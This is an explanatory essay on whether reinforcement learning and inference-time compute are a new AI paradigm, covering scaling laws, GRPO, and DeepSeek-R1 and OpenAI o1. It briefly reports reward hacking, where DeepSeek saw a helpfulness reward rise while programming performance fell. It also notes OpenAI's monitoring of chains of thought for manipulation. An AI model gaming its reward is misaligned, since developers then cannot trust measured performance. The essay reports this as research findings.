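# Are reinforcement learning and inference-time compute new paradigms in AI?

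## What a scaling axis is, and what could make a new one fundamental

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, by learning to predict the next token throughout a very large body of text. For years developers improved these models mainly by making pretraining bigger. From OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the one before, according to Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025).

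In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that had also been trained at length with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model produces attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a higher reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored better with more RL and with more computation used on its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. The computation a model uses to answer a query is called inference-time compute. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the scaling of inference-time compute as widespread across developers.

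Between 2024 and 2025, developers changed the quantity they were scaling but mostly kept the same algorithms. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a Chinese model of the same kind, trained with an RL algorithm that simplifies one from 2017. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found an RL recipe that holds up at large scale "by integrating existing methods, rather than inventing novel methods". People who agree on this still disagree about whether the change was a new paradigm, partly because they mean different things by the word.

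### What a scaling law measures

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the total at roughly six operations per parameter for every training token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By this formula, its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

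What does all that arithmetic buy? One measure is the loss, which records how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen before (lower is better). Another is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates such a measure to the size of the effort. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

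L(C) = aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted constants. When developers choose the model size well for each compute budget, b is about 0.050. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. With the fitted constants, one petaflop-day of training gives a loss of about 2.66, ten give 2.37, and a hundred give 2.11. The first improvement takes nine extra petaflop-days, and the second, which is slightly smaller, takes ninety.

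This is why charts in this field nearly always have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into log L = log a − b log C, a straight line with slope −b. Progress along this line is steady in a sense, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

OpenAI's o1 charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, but accuracy in ordinary percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Ord reads the inference-time chart as a climb from about 20 percent to 80 percent over a hundredfold increase, so the second 30 points took ten times as much additional compute as the first 30. No score can pass 100 percent, so the line has to bend eventually, and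 Ord takes the straight part to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

Scaling laws are fits to data, and people have had to refit them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a constant for the floor below which the loss can't fall. It treats the formula as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. The best-known correction came from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). According to the 2020 fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model over five times bigger but train it on less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should each grow by about 3.2 times instead. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter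 of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### Three axes and who pays for them

A scaling axis is a quantity that developers can raise by factors of ten or more with a roughly predictable gain in capability. Many things that matter in AI don't meet this definition. Network shape doesn't, since Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at constant size and the loss changed by only a few percent. Fixes and tricks don't either, because a developer can gain from each one only once, even if the gain is large. For example, Khatri and colleagues found that doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of their RL training from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61.

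Pretraining compute is the original axis. RL training compute has a weaker claim on paper, because for a long time nobody had a law for it. Khatri and colleagues supplied one. They modelled the pass rate R, the share of attempts that get the right answer, as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is a ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and the second half landed close to the prediction. This is a different animal from the power law. With B equal to 1, for instance, a model at C_mid has half its gain, ten times more compute brings it to 91 percent, and another factor of ten to 99 percent. After that there is almost nothing left to buy, unless the developer changes something that moves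 the ceiling, such as the size of the model.

Developers had room to multiply RL compute. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experiment in training by RL alone, used 3.75 percent as much compute as the model's pretraining, according to figures from Khatri and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), observed that the stages after general pretraining, which often include RL on synthetic tasks, had started to match and overtake it in compute.

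Inference-time compute, the remaining axis, is used every time the model answers a query, whereas the developer carries out pretraining and RL only once. (RL also involves generating a great deal of text, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, but this happens only during training.) A model of Chinchilla's size needs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^15 operations, a tiny fraction of the 6 × 10^23 used to train Chinchilla. But around 400 million such answers use as much compute as the entire training run, and a service with a hundred million users reaches that total after about four answers each. For the first reasoning models (language models that have learned through RL to use a long chain of thought), Ord estimates that RL raised total training compute to about 1.01 times that of the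 base model, the model as it stands after pretraining. Getting most of the headline results, however, took something like 30 times the inference-time compute on every query.

The axes aren't independent, even though compute is spent on each separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that part of the performance a model can reach through RL comes from its pretraining. Planned inference also affects how a model should be pretrained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that developers who plan to sample many answers per question should pretrain a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer from a smaller model takes less compute.

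The number of scaling axes need not be three. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has just two kinds of scaling, training-time and test-time, and classes its own RL method as training-time scaling. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) lists model size, data and compute as axes and adds reward quality. Any argument based on the number of axes therefore depends partly on how they are counted. Splitting the total into pretraining, RL and inference is useful in practice because the three have differently shaped curves and are paid for at different times.

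### Christiano's criterion

In November 2016, eight years before o1, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to say what a fundamental change would be. He was asking whether anyone could usefully work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, before knowing what powerful AI would look like. He described a "prosaic" kind of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) that would reveal no "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" and turn up no "unknown unknowns". If AGI might arrive that way, he argued, researchers already knew roughly what they were dealing with and had no excuse for waiting.

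Christiano called a route to AGI prosaic if a researcher in 2016 could already write down code that might achieve it, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling with the settings. He treated network architectures, optimisation strategies and auxiliary training objectives as details that people would fill in along the way, so a method would have to depart much further from existing ones to fall outside the label. He put the chance that AGI would come this way at more than 10 percent, though he thought it would be surprising if it did.

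He also expected such a system to learn by RL, because he thought pushing other methods past human performance would require new ideas. So using RL doesn't by itself take a system out of the prosaic category. It is less clear what his criterion implies about the combination of 2024, in which RL is applied to a model already trained on a large part of what people have written. That combination could be seen as containing an idea about how intelligence works, or as a detail.

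### Five tests

Christiano's criterion combines questions that are easier to answer separately, and other writers use different criteria. A reader can apply five tests to any supposed breakthrough, and the tests may give different results.

One test of whether a scaling axis is fundamentally new is whether it took a new algorithm. The answer depends on how large a change must be to count. Unlike its 2017 ancestor, PPO, DeepSeek's 2024 algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same question. If changes of that size count, the field produces new algorithms every few months. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold much higher. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes on the scale of completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures, and they count anything that a large research community is already working on at the frontier as an evolution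 of the current paradigm.

A different test is whether there is a new quantity to scale, as defined above. People can settle this by measurement. It also matters for forecasting, because a new axis gives developers another way to turn money into capability when the old one gets expensive. How much weight the test deserves depends on how broadly the old paradigm is defined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines the current paradigm by its reliance on more computation and data, on learning and search as the ways to use them, and on algorithms that make both more efficient. One of its examples is a Go-playing system from 2016 that combined deep RL with search at inference time. Under a definition that broad, a new axis can open within the existing paradigm.

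Another test is whether the training signal, the information that determines how training changes the model, comes from a new source. In pretraining, that information is text, mostly written by people. In the RL behind reasoning models, it is largely a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against software tests. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as "the source of the training signal". Whether this source counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Developers were already using RL on language models before o1, with rewards that stood in for human preferences, and someone still has to supply the problems for an automatic check to mark.

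The "unknown unknowns" half of Christiano's criterion concerns foresight, so it depends on what observers expected as well as on what the machines do. Genewein and colleagues nearly build it into their definition, since they regard true paradigm shifts as hard to predict by nature. Applying it fairly requires specific, dated predictions. "RL will matter" is a much weaker forecast than "a language model that gets rewards only for correct answers will start writing longer and longer chains of thought", which is what DeepSeek observed. Surprise alone is also weak evidence of a fundamental change. The Chinchilla result surprised people who had been training far larger models on far too little text, yet it involved the same kind of network, the same training signal and the same quantities to scale.

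The most demanding test is whether the new method gives a model an ability that the old one could not reach. DeepSeek's case for RL rests on such a claim, that a model that learns to reason from rewards might surpass human examples, while one that learns by imitating them can't. Under power-law scaling, though, very few abilities are strictly out of reach, and those that seem to be are often just too expensive. One way to measure this is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to deliver the same benefit. If the factor is ten, the old method would have got there a little later with a bigger budget, but if it is a million, nobody could pay for the compute, even if the old method might get there in principle.

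## How reasoning models are trained and run

OpenAI announced o1 without publishing its training method. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* described in much more detail how to train a reasoning model.

To train a reasoning model, developers start with a base model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A computer checks only the final answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in successful attempts become a little more likely and the tokens in failed attempts a little less likely. Developers repeat this thousands of times with new problems.

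This training is crude because it grades only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. If an attempt contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. The method works because mistakes are more common in failed attempts, so over many attempts training discourages them more than it reinforces them.

The base model has to succeed occasionally, or RL has nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits that text for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

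### Group relative policy optimization

A training algorithm has to turn a batch of right and wrong attempts into a push of a definite size on each token. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. "Policy" is the RL term for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the language model. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

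A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for the whole group. A_i is the attempt's advantage.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attempt, from the first word of the chain of thought to the answer, receives the same advantage.

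| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model a lot, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. When all eight attempts get the same reward, the problem provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which applies RL to mathematics first and other kinds of reasoning later, discards such groups of attempts. Developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and the set of such problems changes as the model improves.

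GRPO also limits how fast the model can change. Generating text is slow, so DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 attempts at a time and made 16 updates from them. By the later updates, the model has changed slightly since it wrote the attempts. The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the attempt was written, and stops raising it once the ratio passes 1 + ε, which is a 20 percent rise when ε is 0.2. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its earlier value, because a tight limit cut off learning on many tokens.

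Training also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Shao and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.04. DeepSeek cut the weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. Two later papers on tool-using models for mathematics, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop the penalty.

### A method from 1992

The central idea goes back to Ronald Williams's *Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning* (1992), which theoretical work on GRPO such as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) still cites. Write p(o) for the probability that the model produces attempt o, and r(o) for the reward. The expected reward is J = Σ p(o) r(o), summed over all possible attempts. To increase J, a developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters.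 Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇J = Σ p(o) r(o) ∇log p(o)

The right-hand side is an average over attempts that the model itself samples. A developer can therefore estimate it by sampling some attempts, working out how to change the model's parameters to make each one more likely, multiplying each change by that attempt's reward, and averaging the results. The formula requires only the reward's value, not how the reward would have changed if the answer had been slightly different, so a program that outputs only 1 or 0 can be used to train a neural network.

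Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and Σ p ∇log p is therefore zero. But a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. PPO, the 2017 algorithm that GRPO simplifies, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial attempt. This network is usually about as large as the language model, so it uses a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also hard when chains of thought are long, because the language model may later revise what it has written so far. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value model.

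DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at the usual default setting, but nearly caught up once DeepSeek had tuned one parameter. GRPO looks like a way to do what developers could already do, with less compute and less tuning, so it is weak evidence for a new paradigm if a new paradigm requires a new algorithm.

Even RL and imitation are more alike than they sound. Shao and colleagues showed that one general formula covers both. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, people choose the text and every token gets a weight of 1. GRPO, an RL method, instead uses text the model writes, with weights that can be positive or negative.

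### Checks instead of preferences

Before o1, developers mostly used RL on language models to make them helpful and polite. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human preferences are subjective, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* pointed out, but a program can verify answers to mathematics and code problems.

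DeepSeek's mathematics problems required a final answer in a set format, its programming problems came with hidden test cases, and its science questions were multiple-choice. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. In one of its runs with a helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

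GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ingredients, though people often mention them together. Shao and colleagues scored attempts with a trained reward model in their own GRPO experiments, and Williams's formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. Between 2022 and 2025, the source of the training signal changed more than the algorithm did.

Automatic checks have their own weaknesses. A lucky guess on a four-option question earns full marks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Whether an answer can be checked automatically also depends partly on how much work has gone into building the checker. For many contest problems the original test cases weren't public, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate tests, then kept the tests that accepted known correct solutions and caught known wrong ones.

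### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Two charts in OpenAI's announcement of September 12, 2024 show o1's AIME accuracy, with a single attempt per problem, rising with RL compute in one and inference-time compute in the other. The charts cover only this benchmark, and the announcement doesn't state how much compute either axis represents.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of problems with a single attempt at each, and o1 solved 74.4 percent. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83.3 percent, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. In competitive programming, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

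Gains elsewhere were smaller. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 88.0 to 90.8 percent. Human raters preferred o1-preview, an early version, for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This is roughly the pattern to expect from training on answers that a program can check, although OpenAI didn't describe the training data.

OpenAI didn't disclose o1's training algorithm or size. Outsiders didn't know whether o1 and GPT-4o shared a base model, so they couldn't tell how much of the performance gap between them came from RL. OpenAI said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but it didn't say what they were.

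OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and safety. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, for instance, which would be harder if the model had been trained to make its reasoning presentable. Without that training, some of the reasoning might be unfit to show users.

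### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the more informative experiment because DeepSeek removed almost everything except RL. Developers normally fine-tune a base model on example answers before they start RL. DeepSeek skipped that step because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. It prompted the model to reason and then answer, in separately marked sections, but gave no advice about how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using this format.

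Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took a little over eight days on 512 processors, and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 percent. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gave the final score without voting as 71.0 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent, while on the easier levels it reached 90 to 95 percent early in training and stayed there.

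The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was very rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

DeepSeek did not directly reward the model for writing longer attempts or reconsidering its steps. Training probably made checking and backtracking more common because attempts that included them more often ended in a correct answer on hard problems. DeepSeek describes the growth in length as the model's own adaptation, without external modification. This slightly overstates the case, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

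The way GRPO averages over tokens may also have contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length, though it's unclear how much. Shao and colleagues' version averages each attempt's contribution to the update over that attempt's tokens, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is penalized only a tenth as much per token as a wrong attempt of 1,000. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant that averages over all the tokens in the group, which removes the smaller per-token penalty for long wrong attempts.

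R1-Zero's base model had seen plenty of worked reasoning before RL began. Some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. Whether RL created the checking and backtracking or only made them more frequent is a separate dispute that can't be resolved from R1-Zero's training curves.

### From R1-Zero to R1

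R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make a product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek began training R1 by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought. Most of these were R1-Zero's own correct attempts, rewritten in a conversational style by human annotators and another model. DeepSeek then applied RL with automatic checks, plus a reward for staying in one language. It had the model generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The last stage was more RL, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the automatic checks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that preference rewards come last because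 early reasoning skills are fragile, and these rewards are safe to add only once those skills are well established.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad, %) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
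| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, % wins) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1's extra stages improved its performance in programming contests a lot, and its usefulness as an assistant even more. They did little for mathematics, and on two of these tests R1 scored lower than R1-Zero. After the first of these stages, fine-tuning on readable examples, AIME accuracy was 59.0 percent, well below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of examples. The RL stage that followed raised it to 74.0 percent.

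The rewriting is also why R1's chains of thought sound so much like a person thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun, but R1 often uses "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style mostly reflects its own engineering and doesn't show human-like intelligence.

The test problems behind all these scores, or close variants of them, might have been in the training data. R1 still solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. DeepSeek also used R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train smaller models by imitation, which worked better than having them discover reasoning strategies through RL. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by imitation scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale RL scored 47.0 percent.

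*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. By then it had already been "quite influential" among AI researchers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

### Why a longer chain of thought helps

A reasoning model's parameters do not change while it answers a question. Why, then, does writing more text make it better at mathematics?

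A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, one after another. If a model with 100 layers has to answer immediately, its calculation can be only about 100 layers deep. Wider layers let the model do more arithmetic in parallel, but don't lengthen the sequence. Some problems need a long sequence. To trace a computer program through 1,000 steps, for example, one generally needs the result of each step before starting the next.

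The model gets around the limit on depth by writing tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result from the last layer feeds back into the first. Over 10,000 tokens, the same network can carry out a calculation up to a million layers deep. Later passes can also look up stored results from earlier ones, but these lookups alone add no depth, because each layer can read only what lower layers produced.

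Each token a model writes carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. To carry a complicated intermediate result forward, the model has to write it out over many tokens, much as a person doing long division writes down the remainders. Longer outputs help only if the model uses the extra tokens well, and RL trains it to use them to calculate, check and start again.

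Sampling many short answers also uses compute, but it doesn't deepen the calculation, because no attempt can build on or correct another. On mathematics competitions from 2024, R1 solved 61.8 percent of problems with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts per problem use more tokens in total than R1, yet a majority vote among them barely improved the score. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though this isn't a clean test of serial computation because the two models differ in many other ways.

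Parallel attempts help much more when there is a reliable way to identify the good ones. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's scoring identified the correct programs among many wrong ones.

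Reasoning models also write more when a problem is harder. R1 used under 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the simpler competition problems, and more than 18,000 for the hardest. But DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes reasoned for too long about easy questions.

### Tools, agents and softer rewards

R1 couldn't use a calculator or a search engine. DeepSeek had also done little RL on software engineering, because running the evaluations took too long. R1 scored 49.2 percent on a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 42.0 percent for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Developers have since trained reasoning models to use tools and done more RL on software engineering.

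A model with tools can write some reasoning, call a program, receive the output and continue, possibly many times in one attempt. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* train mathematical models to work this way. The training algorithm has changed much less than the environment in which the model acts. Both papers still use the 2024 formula for the advantage, which takes the score of the whole attempt, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. *AgentMath* also raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase, so that the model can learn from unlikely but useful tokens.

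The checks on a model's answers are looser outside mathematics, for example in software. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a method in which the model proposes a fix for a bug and a simple rule compares it with the known correct fix. The resulting model solved 41.0 percent of the problems in a human-verified benchmark of real bugs. Such a rule takes little compute to apply, but it may undervalue a working fix that looks different from the known one.

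Other rewards need a model's judgement. DeepSeek selected some of R1's fine-tuning examples by giving its V3 model the reference answer and an attempt, and asking whether they matched. This check is less strict than a program's, but the known answer limits the judge's errors. Shao and colleagues had earlier used a model to score every step of a solution, and found that this worked better than scoring only the outcome.

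Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so DeepSeek trained a network to reward helpfulness. The training data was 66,000 pairs of answers, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged which answer in each pair was better. DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage, because longer training risked reward hacking. With automatic checks, it could train R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. As long as this difference persists, RL compute is much easier to scale for mathematics and code than for writing. DeepSeek calls extending RL to tasks without a reliable reward "an open challenge".

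## The view that a new axis is a new paradigm

In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay arguing that the United States should restrict China's access to AI chips. The essay begins with an account of how AI models improve, which is the most careful statement of the view that a new scaling axis makes a new paradigm.

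Amodei separates three processes. The first is moving along a scaling curve by spending more. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. The second is shifting the curve by finding a "compute multiplier", a way to get the same result for less money. With a multiplier of 2, the 40 percent model costs $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes finds one of around 2, and very occasionally finds one of around 10. The companies put the savings into smarter models, so total spending keeps rising.

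Amodei writes that the paradigm shifts every once in a while, when "a new type of scaling is added to the training process". His example is RL on chains of thought, which developers began to scale in 2024.

Amodei thought this had brought the industry to a "crossover point", where a powerful new paradigm was so early on its curve that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for a huge improvement. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending brings the same gain on either axis. A company that has spent $100 million on pretraining and $0.1 million on RL can then get its next gain by spending another $900 million on pretraining or another $0.9 million on RL. After three tenfold increases in RL spending, the next gain costs the same on either axis. Amodei expected RL's advantage to end quickly, because companies were already trying to raise RL spending to hundreds of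 millions of dollars and then billions. Until then, several companies could produce good reasoning models if they started from strong pretrained models.

At any one moment, a new axis is hard to tell apart from a compute multiplier, since either one gives a better model for the same amount of pretraining compute. The difference appears as developers keep scaling, because a multiplier gives its gain only once. Suppose that ten times as much pretraining adds 20 points to a score, as in Amodei's example, and ten times as much RL adds 10. The first tenfold increase in RL raises the score as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, which is good but not exceptional by Amodei's standards. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the compute-equivalent gain by another 3.2, so after three increases the total gain is about 32.

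### How an old algorithm could start a new paradigm

People who hold this view mostly begin by claiming that AI has advanced because researchers found things to scale. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, the hosts credited every breakthrough in AI to "a core scaling insight". Wei defines scaling more precisely in *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of lecture slides from his time at OpenAI, as moving along "a continuous axis" and expecting sustained improvement. A developer with such an axis can make progress by spending money, possibly a lot of it, instead of having to find a new idea for each improvement.

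On this view, one axis isn't enough because each gets harder to use. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, explained this for pretraining in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). A large pretraining run fills a company's data center for months. A much larger one generally requires a new data center, which takes years, whereas RL in 2025 could improve within six months.

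Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had made a similar case soon after its release, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. People were worried that pretraining was becoming too expensive and might run out of data. Brown thought o1 mattered less for what it could already do than for opening a "different dimension for scaling that is so far pretty untapped". In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) argued that there was so much room to scale because, although training costs had grown rapidly, a query to ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

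In *Late o1 Thoughts* (2024), the AI safety researcher Alex Irpan argued that extra computation per query could be a good substitute for extra training. An earlier study of the board game Hex had found that a program could make up for ten times less training by using 15 times more computation during play. This is a favorable trade because the actual amounts differ by a factor of about 100 million. Irpan compares it to choosing between spending a million dollars more on training and one cent more per query, though a service that handled more than 100 million queries would eventually spend more on the second option. He suspected that the exchange rate would be several orders of magnitude worse on messier problems than Hex, but he thought the gap was large enough that any believer in scaling had to check.

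If progress depends on what developers can scale, a new scalable quantity changes the course of progress even if the algorithm is old. People who hold this view can therefore accept the argument Josh McGrath of OpenAI made in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that RL from human feedback and RL with verifiable rewards are both policy gradient methods, the family that includes Williams's 1992 formula, and that they differ in their input data. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* compares the change to one in computer processors. When manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds, they put several cores on each chip, and anyone who measured progress by clock speed alone would have missed the gains that followed.

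Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) after a full year of RL scaling. He puts RL with verifiable rewards first in a list of "paradigm changes". He explains that the older stages after pretraining were short because they needed little computation. RL against automatic checks could run for much longer, and it gave so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Models in 2025 therefore stayed about the same size but had far longer RL runs, which he credits with most of the year's progress. Developers also got "a whole new knob" for controlling how long a model thinks. Karpathy gives no compute figures, but his account fits what Genewein and colleagues observed about compute in the later stages of training.

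### Too many axes

If every scalable quantity makes a paradigm, there may be many paradigms. Developers can also increase the context length (how much text a model can take in at once), the number of answers they sample, or the number of copies of a model that work together as agents. Wei's definition seems to include all of these, as long as increasing them keeps helping.

Mixture-of-experts models show that the same technique can be classed as a new dimension or as a multiplier. Such a model uses only some of its many sub-networks for each token, so developers can add parameters without a matching increase in computation. Irpan compares computation to water filling a bowl. In his comparison, most developers build a bigger bowl, while a mixture of experts uses more bowls. He thinks o1 is similar, because it too adds a dimension along which developers can spend compute. But Amodei lists mixture-of-experts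 among DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, which makes it a shift of the curve, and neither he nor Irpan calls it a paradigm.

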